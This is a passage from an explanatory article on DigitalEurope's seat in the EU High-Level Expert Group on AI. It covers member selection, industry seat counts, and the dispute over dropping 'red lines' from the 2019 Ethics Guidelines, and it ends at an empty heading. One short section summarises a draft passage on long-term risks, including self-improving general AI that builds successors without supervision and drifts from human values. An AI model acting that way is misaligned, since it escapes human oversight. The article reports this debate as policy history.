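# DigitalEurope's role in the EU High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence

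## The expert group and DigitalEurope's seat in it

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG, or simply the expert group) was an advisory body of the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union. Between June 2018 and July 2020 it wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, a voluntary framework for organisations that build or use AI systems, and several documents of policy advice. Its members came from universities, companies, business associations and civil society. One of them was Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of DigitalEurope, a Brussels trade association whose members are technology companies and national industry associations. (The association writes its own name in capitals.)

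The group is best known for a dispute over "red lines", uses of AI to be ruled out whatever their benefits. Its members had worked on these, but the published Ethics Guidelines contain no such list. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, blamed pressure from industry. Whether he was right depends partly on who controlled the text and whom Bonefeld-Dahl represented.

### Why the Commission set up the group

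In April 2018, after the EU's heads of government had asked for a European approach to AI, the Commission published a strategy with three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the expert group for the Commission and later wrote about it as a legal researcher, gives a practical reason for setting it up in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Ethical principles for AI were multiplying, with separate projects under way in Denmark, Finland, Britain and Germany, and a company trading across the single market could not tell which to follow.

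Competition was the other motive. According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), Khalil Rouhana told the new members that Europe lagged behind the United States and Asia in AI investment and had to correct this. Rouhana was deputy head of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, which ran the group. The mandate therefore covered industrial policy as well as ethics from the first day, and a trade association's membership was consistent with it.

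The mandate itself is in the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, which opened on 9 March 2018. The Commission wanted three things:

- recommendations on the medium- and long-term challenges and opportunities of AI, as material for future policy and for the review of existing laws;
- help in running the European AI Alliance, an open online forum through which outsiders could comment on the group's work;
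- a proposal for ethics guidelines, covering matters such as fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work, democracy and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

According to a footnote to the timetable in the call, none of the resulting documents would bind the Commission to any follow-up. Smuha writes that the Commission has around 700 active expert groups, none of which can create binding rules. The AI group could decide only its own text, so a company that ignored the Ethics Guidelines broke no law, and a red line in them would not have been a legal ban.

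Anyone who hoped for or feared binding rules on AI still had reason to care which uses the experts condemned and in what terms. The Commission seldom responds to an expert report with a formal policy statement, but it did so for the guidelines on the day they came out. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) endorsed their seven main requirements and encouraged companies and public bodies to apply them. The public register of expert groups, as copied in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), also lists help with legislative proposals among the group's tasks.

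### How the group worked

DG CONNECT had planned for up to 30 members. It appointed 52 from nearly 500 applicants, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The department also convened the meetings and supplied the secretariat. At the first meeting, on 27 June 2018, Rouhana announced that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, would chair the group. Under the call, the department was to appoint a chair on the group's recommendation, but the minutes mention only the announcement and no recommendation.

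Two working groups divided the expert group's main task. Nozha Boujemaa, a French computer scientist, chaired the working group on the Ethics Guidelines. Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, chaired the one on the Policy and Investment Recommendations. Under the expert group's rules of procedure, DG CONNECT appointed both chairs, and the full membership had to adopt every final text.

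Most of the writing happened in subgroups. Slides from the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), held on 8 November, show twelve drafting subgroups working in two sessions. One was titled "Red Lines", another was preparing a checklist from practical cases, and a third dealt with policy and regulation. Every member was to join the core writing team of two subgroups. Rapporteurs coordinated the drafting, and members who shared responsibility for a section were co-rapporteurs. Rapporteurs had considerable influence over structure and phrasing but no power to adopt anything.

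The group adopted documents by consensus as far as possible. If consensus failed, a simple majority could decide, and members who had voted against or abstained could attach their reasons. Smuha argues that consensus stopped any one set of interests from imposing its views on the rest. That is fair, but consensus also lets members hold out against a sentence until the others soften it, which the others may prefer to a vote when the deadline is tight. Every member signed the Ethics Guidelines and nobody wrote a dissent, but a note on the document's first page warns that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it.

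The rules also made the group's deliberations confidential. Agendas and minutes were public, but the minutes of the first meeting mostly attribute views to "the group" or "the groups" rather than to named members. Most evidence of who pushed for which change therefore comes from the successive drafts and from what members said later.

Outsiders had one formal chance to change the guidelines, after the group published a draft on 18 December 2018. The group took comments through an online form for six weeks, and more than 500 people and organisations replied. Representatives of the member states commented at a meeting on 22 January 2019. Some commenters objected that the draft blurred ethics and law, and that it might encourage "ethics washing", the use of ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace binding rules. In response, a small legal task force from the group reviewed the text, separated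 legal duties from ethical ones, and stressed that the guidelines were not meant to replace present or future regulation.

The Commission gave the group only nine months from its first meeting to produce the final guidelines, a schedule that members criticised. The group was also working on its policy recommendations during that period.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June 2018 | The Commission appoints the members and opens the European AI Alliance |
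| 27 June 2018 | First meeting, in Brussels |
| 20 September 2018 | First workshop, on trusted AI, transparency, use cases and industry uptake |
| 8 November 2018 | Drafting subgroups meet in Brussels |
| 18 December 2018 | Draft Ethics Guidelines; six-week public consultation begins |
| 18–19 March 2019 | Last meeting before the group adopts the Ethics Guidelines |
| 8 April 2019 | Final Ethics Guidelines, with a separate paper defining AI |
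| 26 June 2019 | Policy and Investment Recommendations (33 recommendations); trial of the assessment list begins |
| Summer 2019 | The Commission extends the group's mandate by a year |
| 1 December 2019 | Trial of the assessment list ends |
| 17 July 2020 | Revised assessment list, known as ALTAI |
| 23 July 2020 | Sectoral Considerations, on applying the recommendations in the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing; the group's work ends |

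Membership changed slightly over these two years. Breton (2022) said in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* that substitutes from a reserve list had replaced members who left, and that the group finished with 50 experts.

### What the Ethics Guidelines contain

The final document moves from the abstract to the concrete, starting with a definition of trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. A lawful system complies with existing legislation. An ethical one respects certain principles even where no law covers them, and a robust one works reliably, because a system built with good intentions can still do harm. The December draft had only two components because it combined law and ethics, which the legal task force later split.

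Four principles follow, which the group drew from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how and why a system reached its result). From these the group derived seven requirements for AI systems:

1. **Human agency and oversight.** People can make informed choices about the system and can supervise it.
2. **Technical robustness and safety.** The system withstands attacks and errors, and has a fallback plan.
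3. **Privacy and data governance.** Personal data is protected, and the data behind the system is of good quality.
4. **Transparency.** Decisions are traceable, and users know that they are dealing with an AI system.
5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** Developers avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being.** The effects on society, democracy and the environment count too.
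7. **Accountability.** Auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms have a means of redress.

The assessment list turns the seven requirements into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. No outside authority checks the answers. The group had hoped to try the questions on real cases before publishing them but ran out of time, so it released the list in April 2019 as a trial version and asked the Commission to organise a test. Companies and public bodies then reported their experience through a survey, interviews and the AI Alliance. A closing section of the guidelines gives examples of beneficial uses of AI and of "critical concerns", the term used where some members had wanted red lines.

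### DigitalEurope and its director general

DigitalEurope describes its purpose as shaping European policy on behalf of its members. In an April 2021 brochure, it counted 82 corporations and 39 national trade associations as members, and through them 35,000 businesses (DIGITALEUROPE, 2021). It had more than twenty staff and had managed over twenty European projects in the previous decade.

*The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy et al., 2021), published by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, compares the lobbying budgets that digital companies and associations declare in the EU. DigitalEurope declared the largest budget among the trade associations, at €1.25 million, and had 15 lobbyists. The next two, DOT Europe and BSA, declared €500,000 each. DigitalEurope's largest members spent far more on their own lobbying; Google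 alone declared €5.75 million. The figures date from a year after the expert group ended, so they are only an approximate guide to DigitalEurope's scale in 2018–2020. They also cover only lobbying, not the association's whole income.

Part of DIGITALEUROPE's work is bringing officials and companies together. Its *List of Speakers* (2019), for an event that February, includes a member of the European Parliament and several Commission officials alongside people from Intel, Oracle and Schneider Electric. One of the officials came from DG CONNECT, the department that ran the expert group, which was revising its draft guidelines at the time. Such contact is ordinary in Brussels and does not prove any influence on the guidelines, but it does mean that the expert group was only one of the association's routes to the department.

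Bank and colleagues list Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Huawei among DigitalEurope's members, alongside companies such as Airbus and Bayer whose main business is in other industries. Corporate Europe Observatory has repeatedly treated the association as a voice of "Big Tech". DIGITALEUROPE (2026) has since rejected that description, saying that the large technology firms are a small part of a broad membership. The board named in the 2021 brochure gives the association some support. Ten of its twenty members came from national associations and ten from companies, including Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens. Of the five large American firms listed above, only Microsoft had a seat. The list does not show how much influence each member had in private, but DigitalEurope is more accurately described as representing the technology industry, European and American, than as representing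 "Big Tech".

Bonefeld-Dahl brought the group knowledge of companies and of how to represent them. According to DIGITALEUROPE (2017), before her appointment in March 2017 she had held international posts at IBM and Oracle, run the company GLOBIT and chaired the Danish ICT association, which grew by half under her leadership. She had also sat on DigitalEurope's executive board. The European Commission's biography, *Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl*, also lists seats on several advisory bodies, including one for NATO's secretary general, but mentions no research in AI or ethics.

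The call for applications offered three kinds of seat. Individuals could join in a personal capacity, but had to declare their interests and act independently and in the public interest. Others could represent an interest shared by several organisations. An organisation could also be a member itself and nominate its representative. Only the first kind of seat would have required Bonefeld-Dahl to set aside her employer's position.

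The evidence suggests that the seat belonged to the association. In *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020), published on the day the group finished, DIGITALEUROPE wrote that it had itself been a member since June 2018. The Commission's biography calls Bonefeld-Dahl the member, and the minutes list her by name, but both are weak evidence against this. The minutes list everyone by name, including Lorena Jaume-Palasí, whose seat belonged to the organisation she represented, AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decision-making. None of these documents gives the formal category of DigitalEurope's seat, but the association's statement is hard to reconcile with a purely personal appointment. Bonefeld-Dahl probably sat in the group as the representative of DigitalEurope's members.

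She was co-rapporteur for the assessment list in the group's Ethics Guidelines. She uses that title in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement issued the day the Guidelines were published. She was also co-rapporteur for the governance and regulation chapter of the Policy and Investment Recommendations, the part of the group's advice closest to future law.

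## How many seats industry held and how members were chosen

Bonefeld-Dahl was one of more than twenty members of the expert group who came from business. Industry probably held 44 to 46 per cent of the seats, a little less than the half that some critics claimed.

### The competing counts

According to Metzinger, the group had 23 people from companies, 19 academics and 10 people from civil society. The journalists Klöver and Fanta also count 23 people from companies in *No red lines*, which AlgorithmWatch published in English when the Ethics Guidelines came out, but they add lobbying associations to reach 26, half the group. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), an investigation by the Brussels news site EUobserver, also gives 26, but out of 56 members. The Commission's final tally, which Breton gave to the European Parliament in January 2022, is 23 out of 50.

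The European Commission's *europa.eu AI* (2018) lists the group's 52 members as of 20 July 2018 with a post or profession for each, which makes a check possible. The last row of the table sorts the members on that basis.

| Count | Total | Industry | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger | 52 | 23 (44%) | 19 (37%) | 10 (19%) | no separate figure |
| Klöver and Fanta, companies only | 52 | 23 (44%) | no figure | 10 (19%) | no separate figure |
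| Klöver and Fanta, with lobbying associations | 52 | 26 (50%) | no figure | 10 (19%) | no separate figure |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 (46%) | 21 (38%) | 6 (11%) | 3 (5%) |
| Breton, final membership | 50 | 23 (46%) | 17 (34%) | 6 (12%) | 4 (8%) |
| European Commission list, July 2018 | 52 | 20 (38%), plus up to 4 unclear | 18 (35%) | 7 (13%) | 3 (6%) |

The July 2018 list has 20 industry members. Sixteen have company posts, including the chair, Ala-Pietilä, and four are from trade associations: DigitalEurope, Orgalime, the Federation of German Industries and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance. Four other members have descriptions that fit no category. They are Loubna Bouarfa, a "machine learning expert"; the solicitor Robert Kroplewski; the data-mining consultant Françoise Soulié Fogelman; and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

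If three of the four unclear members count as industry and one as academia, and public bodies are grouped with civil society, the totals are 23, 19 and 10. These match Metzinger's figures, so his 23 "companies" very likely already include the trade associations. In that case, Klöver and Fanta counted some associations twice to reach 26. This is a reconstruction, and the membership had changed a little by the time they wrote, since they name Airbus, which is not on the July 2018 list. But even if all four unclear members count as industry, the original group had 24 people from business, not 26.

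EUobserver's total of 56 members seems to be more than the group ever had at one time. The Commission appointed 52 people, and the group ended with 50. EUobserver probably counted both the members who left and the people who replaced them. If so, its 26 business members would include some who never sat in the group at the same time.

Counts of civil society seats differ mostly because the figure of ten includes public agencies, such as the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the Agency for Digital Italy. Excluding those agencies, consumer groups, trade unions, digital-rights groups and similar organisations had six or seven seats. Breton said that the Commission had replaced departing members with similar people "whenever possible". If industry did start with 23 seats, it lost none over the two years, while academia went from 19 to 17.

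### How the Commission chose members

The European Commission published the selection criteria in its call for applications, although Thiébaut Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in the group, complained to EUobserver that "we don't even know the criteria". All applicants needed good English and relevant experience of AI or its applications, which could come from business, law, ethics, consumer protection or many other listed fields. Applicants for a personal seat also had to be free of conflicts of interest. Those applying to represent a shared interest had to show that they could do so effectively, and organisations had to propose someone suitably competent and senior.

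Weber's argument about how the Commission weighed these criteria was stronger, because nearly any mix of members could have met the standard in the call. The call set no quota for any sector. It required DG CONNECT to seek a balance of know-how and interests "as far as possible", given the group's tasks and the applications received.

Members' duties depended on their type of seat. Those with personal seats had to act independently, and they declared their own and their close family's interests on a form. The form asked about jobs, consultancy and advisory posts in the previous five years, and investments of more than €10,000 in any company with an interest in AI. It also asked whether such a company had supported the applicant's research institution. A declared interest did not automatically disqualify an applicant. If DG CONNECT found a conflict, it could refuse the appointment, exclude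 the person from certain drafting or votes, or offer them a seat as the representative of a shared interest.

Organisations did not fill in such a form. They had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public database of lobbyists, and DG CONNECT could reject an unsuitable representative. So the conflict-of-interest rules applied to a professor with a Google research grant but not to Google's representative, if the company held the seat. This makes some sense because a company's interest is obvious and a professor's may not be, but it meant the rules could not limit how many seats industry held.

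### The objections and the Commission's answers

Ursula Pachl, deputy director general of the European consumer organisation BEUC and a member of the group, told Klöver and Fanta that industry dominated it too much for its mandate. She gave the example of the German software company SAP, which she said had three links to the group. Markus Noga ran machine learning at SAP, Ala-Pietilä sat on its supervisory board, and SAP belonged to DigitalEurope. The link through DigitalEurope was weaker than the one through Noga, an SAP executive, because DigitalEurope had dozens of other corporate members to satisfy. Pachl also found it remarkable that a body writing about AI had no academic expert on data protection.

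The trade unions nearly had no European-level representation. According to EUobserver, ETUC got its seat only after one of its member unions withdrew to make room. This must have happened early, because the European Commission's minutes list ETUC's Weber among those present at the first meeting, on 27 June 2018. The way ETUC got its seat suggests that the Commission had not set out to include the main union confederation.

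EUobserver also reported that internal documents showed an earlier plan with more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. The public call provides no evidence for or against this. But the Commission appointed far more members than it had first planned, so it could have added members representing other interests without removing any companies.

Breton defended the result by saying that the group's two main documents were broad, so the Commission needed companies "of different types and sizes from different sectors". The companies on the July 2018 list were varied, and included a bank, an insurer, a carmaker, a chip manufacturer, telecoms operators and the fashion retailer Zalando. A Commission spokesperson similarly told EUobserver that the group had few ethicists (Klöver and Fanta counted four) because its work "didn't only focus on ethics".

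This is a good argument for including many companies in the group when the subject is investment. It is weaker for the Ethics Guidelines, which the same full membership had to adopt. It also doesn't explain why workers, consumers, patients and people subject to police or welfare systems needed only six or seven representatives, when their interests vary at least as much as those of companies.

Bonefeld-Dahl saw no problem with the group's makeup. EUobserver quotes her as calling the group "very diverse", with "members from all types of backgrounds", and describing herself as a "strong believer of this diversity". The members did come from a range of professions, but the objection was to the proportions, which she does not address in the quoted remarks.

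The same argument has returned with the Advisory Forum, which the Commission set up in June 2026 to advise on applying the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. ECNL, a civil society organisation with a seat on the Forum, counts 36 registered non-profits among the 174 selected members, or 21 per cent, in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). This is higher than the expert group's 12 per cent for civil society, but the figures are not directly comparable because business associations can also be non-profits. The Forum has a safeguard that the expert group lacked: one of its two co-chairs represents commercial views and the other non-commercial ones, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The Commission's general description of the Forum does not mention DigitalEurope or list the selected members, whose names it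 leaves to the register of expert groups, so it does not show whether the association has a seat.

### Academics with technology funding

Seat counts also imply that the academics were independent of industry, which EUobserver questioned. It found that at least nine academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. These institutions included the technical universities of Munich, Vienna and Delft and the French research institute Inria.

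Two members received particular attention for their ties to technology companies. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, headed a Digital Ethics Lab that Google and Microsoft funded, and declared money from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles. While in the expert group, he also joined an AI advisory council that Google announced in 2019 and cancelled a week later. Andrea Renda held the "Google Chair" of digital innovation at the College of Europe from 2017 to 2020 and was a senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank whose corporate members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

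Floridi and Renda both denied any conflict of interest. Floridi said that he did all his research and advisory work with full academic freedom. Renda said that Google had taken no part in choosing him for the chair and had never interfered in his work, and that he had been an independent member of the group. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared technology companies' lobbying with that of the tobacco industry, told EUobserver that money need not change anyone's mind, but that academics who dislike the companies are less likely to apply for posts the companies fund. As a result, there may be few critics of the companies among the people a government considers experts.

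Under the call, each interest form was to be public while its author held a personal seat, but the Commission refused EUobserver's request for the forms because they contained personal data. In January 2022, Breton said that officials had checked the forms and made sure that the members met the criterion. He did not say whether anyone had declared an interest or faced restrictions.

Still, adding those nine people to industry's total would be a mistake, because funding ties are a reason to look at what a member did but poor evidence of it. Sabine Köszegi, who taught at the Technical University of Vienna, one of the institutions on EUobserver's list, was among those who objected to copying text from Google. The digital-rights group Access Now takes some money from technology companies but argued for red lines.

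### From seats to influence

Industry held 23 of the 52 seats, four short of a simple majority, so it could not have won a vote by itself. It needed only three allies to block a text, since 26 members withholding their support would have been enough. But the group worked by consensus, and in that setting a few determined members can have as much effect as twenty. Pachl's complaint about the composition matters less for voting than for the discussions, where nearly half the members worked for companies or their associations.

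Any member could threaten to leave. Metzinger alleges that industry members did so over the red lines. According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and another academic, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, also did so, over a section on long-term risks such as artificial consciousness, which shrank to a footnote. The threat can be as effective from a member whose name lends the document credibility as from a company.

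The companies did not always agree. Zalando's Urs Bergmann worked with Metzinger on the red lines. When Google's Jakob Uszkoreit proposed pasting part of his company's ethics principles into the group's text, the others refused, and after a heated discussion the group also decided not to write its drafts in Google Docs. These episodes show that one large company could not dictate to the group. They are weaker evidence about matters on which companies had a common interest, because a carmaker or a bank loses nothing when the group rejects Google's wording, but an outright ban on some use of AI might worry all of them.

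DigitalEurope counted as one member in a vote, but it could make a difference by speaking for many companies. Through Bonefeld-Dahl, it represented Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, four of its largest members, which had no seats of their own on the July 2018 list. It also gave a second voice to Google, SAP and Nokia, which had their own people in the group. Because its members were in many lines of business, it had good reason to concentrate on the objections they shared.

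DigitalEurope could also devote staff time to the group. Members received travel expenses but no pay, and the call expected them to attend four to seven meetings a year, comment on drafts and sometimes act as rapporteurs. Uszkoreit and Bergmann did this on top of technical jobs. Bonefeld-Dahl's job, like Pachl's and Weber's, was to influence EU policy, and she took on drafting posts for both of the group's main documents. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that industry members had tried to play down the risks of AI and that Bonefeld-Dahl had done so more than anyone. Pachl was an opponent in the negotiations, and Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on her account.

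## How the red lines disappeared from the Ethics Guidelines

The expert group dropped the term "red lines" before it published any draft of the Ethics Guidelines. When the public consultation opened on 18 December 2018, the uses of AI once called red lines were already under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", so the 500 or more outside comments cannot have caused the change. Metzinger blames the group's industry members. Pachl blames Bonefeld-Dahl in particular, but there is less evidence for this narrower claim.

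### Three versions of the text

Freshfields, a law firm that had taken part in the group's workshops, quotes a leaked draft from before the consultation in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. The draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", with a non-exhaustive list of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". Freshfields does not reproduce the list. The best guide to it is what Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta about the uses he and Bergmann wanted to rule out: research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as in China, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

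Section 5 of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the version for public consultation, covers all four subjects and a fifth, long-term risks. The wording is much weaker. The group wrote of "a balance" between what people can and should do with AI, and of "due care" over what they should not do, instead of listing uses that should not happen. It added that it might later shorten the list of subjects.

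At the start of the section, members acknowledged that they had held "lively discussions" and had not agreed on how far, if at all, the listed uses raised concerns, so they asked the public to comment on this point. Some members evidently thought that parts of the list did not deserve even the weaker heading.

The final text of April 2019 also moved the concerns out of Chapter I, where they had been next to the rights and principles that everyone working with AI was supposed to respect. According to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, they appeared as examples in the last section of Chapter III, after examples of how AI could benefit the climate and health.

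| Use | What Metzinger and Bergmann proposed | December 2018 draft | April 2019 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Rule out automated identification by facial recognition | Strong concerns unless existing law or core values clearly justify it | Example of a critical concern, with tracking |
| Covert AI | Rule out AI in disguise | People must know, or be able to check, that they are dealing with a machine | Example of a critical concern; disclosure is also part of the transparency requirement |
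| Citizen scoring | Rule out scoring as in China | Concern about large-scale moral scoring by public authorities | Example of a critical concern |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Rule out research on them | Support for the European Parliament's 2018 resolution | Support for a binding international ban |
| Long-term risks | Not among the four uses above | Disputed passage with three scenarios | Scenarios named only in a footnote |

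### What happened to each item

The group wrote in December that identifying people was sometimes desirable, for instance to detect fraud, money laundering or terrorist financing. Where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly justified identification, it said, the default assumption should be that the person had not consented. The group also noted that people online consent without thinking, and it wanted developers to find new ways for them to give "verified consent". This standard is demanding, but it lets a company or police force argue that its own use is justified, which a red line would not. The final version still gives face recognition and other involuntary biometric methods as examples of identification, according to Biometric Update's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI published by European Commission*.

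The red line on covert AI was weakened the least. Under the December draft, developers and deployers had to ensure that people always knew whether they were dealing with a human or a machine. They could do this by letting people ask and check. The group acknowledged borderline cases, such as a human voice filtered by an AI system. By April, disclosure was also part of one of the seven main requirements, so the red line survived in substance as a duty to inform.

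The item on citizen scoring had so many qualifications that it excluded very little. Its title was "Normative & Mass Citizen Scoring without consent in deviation of Fundamental Rights", and a government could deny that its system met any one of those conditions. For scoring in a limited field, such as schools or driving licences, the group asked for transparency and "ideally" a way to opt out. Yet five pages earlier, under citizens' rights, the same draft contains the sentence "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which is effectively a red line. The two passages are hard to reconcile and probably came from different subgroups working in a hurry.

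Lethal autonomous weapons are systems that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The December passage warns of an uncontrollable arms race, but also claims that such weapons could reduce collateral damage. It ends by supporting a European Parliament resolution, adopted in September 2018 by 566 votes to 47, that called for negotiations on a binding international ban. The final text kept that support, Petitjean reported in *"Prudent" guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* for the news service Agence Europe. The published guidelines therefore backed one prohibition, but governments would have had to negotiate it, whereas Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out research on these weapons in Europe.

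### Metzinger's account

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Bergmann to define non-negotiable values. They held several workshops and drew up their list. Then, he said, many industry representatives pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document.

Three years later, Metzinger told EUobserver that after several meetings the chair, Ala-Pietilä, had instructed him to take out every reference to "non-negotiable" uses of AI. He said industry members had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving."

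The two accounts fit together, and the drafts changed in the way Metzinger describes, but they do not show who asked for the change. Metzinger does not name the members who threatened to leave, and neither article includes a reply from Ala-Pietilä. As chair, Ala-Pietilä needed 52 people to agree by December, and he might have given the same instruction simply to keep the group together. That would be consistent with Metzinger's account, since a chair trying to keep the group together would worry about members threatening to leave.

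The final guidelines kept some non-negotiable principles, so Metzinger went too far when he told Klöver and Fanta, "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document". Smuha quotes two of the relevant passages. In one, the group states that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may balance them against other aims. In the other, it concludes that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on the AI system "should not proceed in that form".

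Metzinger was more exact in his slides for a talk at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, shortly before the guidelines were published. He wrote that there were no longer any non-negotiable red lines, but that there could be situations without any ethically acceptable trade-off. Under the final text, each organisation decides whether its system has reached that point, whereas a red line would have specified the unacceptable use in advance.

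### Ethics washing and "the best in the world"

His full definition of ethics washing, in the same slides, is organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, postpone, avoid, deter from or substitute for policy making or regulation. He wanted binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate rules.

Metzinger applied the term "ethics washing" to the group's own work in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an opinion piece published in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when the guidelines came out. He called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on its subject, since the United States and China had nothing comparable. In longer extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense",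 because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that robust AI would just make a dishonest company more effective at behaving badly. He thought that only the next European Commission could now draw convincing red lines.

Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes Metzinger as calling the legal basis in European fundamental values "excellent" and the abstract principles "at least acceptable". But Metzinger thought the group had "destroyed" the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who had worked with him on passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment.

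It is harder to establish whether this was ethics washing by Metzinger's own definition, because the definition depends on purpose. The ethics work did delay the discussion of law. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its talks on legislation in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late. But even the December draft stated that the guidelines were not meant to replace or discourage regulation, and Smuha points out that nobody ever declared a moratorium on new rules. Companies may well have welcomed the delay, but there is little evidence that the Commission set up the group to create it.

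Metzinger later directed much of his criticism at the Commission. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background, 2020), he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained that the Commission had written its February 2020 White Paper on AI without the group's direct input. They concluded that the few ethicists among the members had been "nothing but a fig leaf". But in a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger still called the basic European idea "goldrichtig" (dead right), because ethically trustworthy technology could give Europe something to sell that its competitors lacked.

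### Pachl's claim about Bonefeld-Dahl

Metzinger's accusation is against industry members in general. In the remarks that Klöver and Fanta and EUobserver quote, he names neither Bonefeld-Dahl nor DigitalEurope.

Pachl, the consumer organisation's representative, told Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed from the document. As a member of the group, Pachl was in a position to know, but she also opposed Bonefeld-Dahl in its arguments about regulation. The article paraphrases her on this point and mentions no meeting, proposal or exchange at which it happened.

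Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, whose article first appeared on the German news site netzpolitik.org, and she did not respond to EUobserver in 2022. Her silence is only weak evidence that Pachl's version is true, because the group's deliberations were confidential and lobbyists often prefer not to discuss negotiations.

Bonefeld-Dahl very probably argued against the term, since she headed a technology association and, by Metzinger's account, many other industry members were arguing against it. Pachl is the only source for the much stronger claim that she secured its removal. That claim also fits a little awkwardly with Metzinger's account, in which several industry members make the threat and the chair gives the instruction.

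### The passage on long-term risks

The fifth item has a different history. In the December draft it carried its own warning that the passage had "proven to be highly controversial". It named three possible developments:

- **Artificial consciousness**, meaning AI systems with subjective experience. A footnote to the passage warns that such systems might suffer in large numbers and might need rights.
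- **Artificial moral agents**, which would reach their own moral judgements and act on them. They could make it unclear which humans were responsible for the outcome.
- **Self-improving general AI**, which would build more powerful successors without supervision. It might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had been careful.

The draft Ethics Guidelines included all three because of their expected harm. The draft accepted that they might be very unlikely and seemed to belong to the very distant future, but it argued that the damage could be very great, so society should keep such risks in view and fund research to reduce the uncertainty.

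Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw over this passage. Smuha writes that the subject caused more discussion than any other, and that members were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting before adoption. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they disagreed about whether these scenarios counted as risks. Respondents to the consultation were just as divided. The footnote that replaced the passage records that some members took the scenarios seriously and "many others" thought them unrealistic.

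Metzinger's case against industry is weaker on long-term risks. He listed them among the substance he said the group had destroyed, but the only members reported by name as threatening to leave over them were professors. The companies may still be to blame for the other four items, where the objections were different because nobody disputed that facial recognition or citizen scoring existed.

### How others in the room described the drafting

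Smuha, who coordinated the group and saw the negotiations from the Commission's side, writes that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points. Her examples are general AI and the "principle of beneficence", or "do good". Beneficence was the first of five principles in the December draft, where it covered prosperity, value creation and "wealth maximization", but it is not among the four in the final text. Companies had no obvious reason to want that language removed, so its removal is evidence that they did not control the whole document. But Smuha does not give red lines as an example, so her remark does not show who opposed them.

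Hasselbalch, a member with a background in data ethics, gives a more mixed picture in *A human centric approach to AI*, written on the day of the launch. She agrees that members clashed over how to balance risks and opportunities, but thinks the public story of industry against civil society was very simplistic, because both camps had competing interests within them. Overall, she judged the negotiation a success. She also writes "red lines/critical concerns" as though the two terms were interchangeable, although the difference between them was central for Metzinger. She says the group had considered them from the outset.

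Hasselbalch did, however, call for an end to secrecy about how such groups choose their members and about the interests behind each negotiating position. She does not say in her account who wanted the stronger term removed.

The group's refusal to copy Google's principles is the clearest case of a large company failing to get its way. Köszegi told EUobserver that there was nothing wrong with the principles themselves, but that Google's actual conduct made people angry. Weber recalled the answer as "sorry – but no". Still, Google was trying to add text, and Uszkoreit needed everyone's agreement to do so under the consensus rule. Keeping words out was far easier, because the opponents of "non-negotiable" only had to keep withholding their agreement.

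### Whether fixed bans belonged in the guidelines

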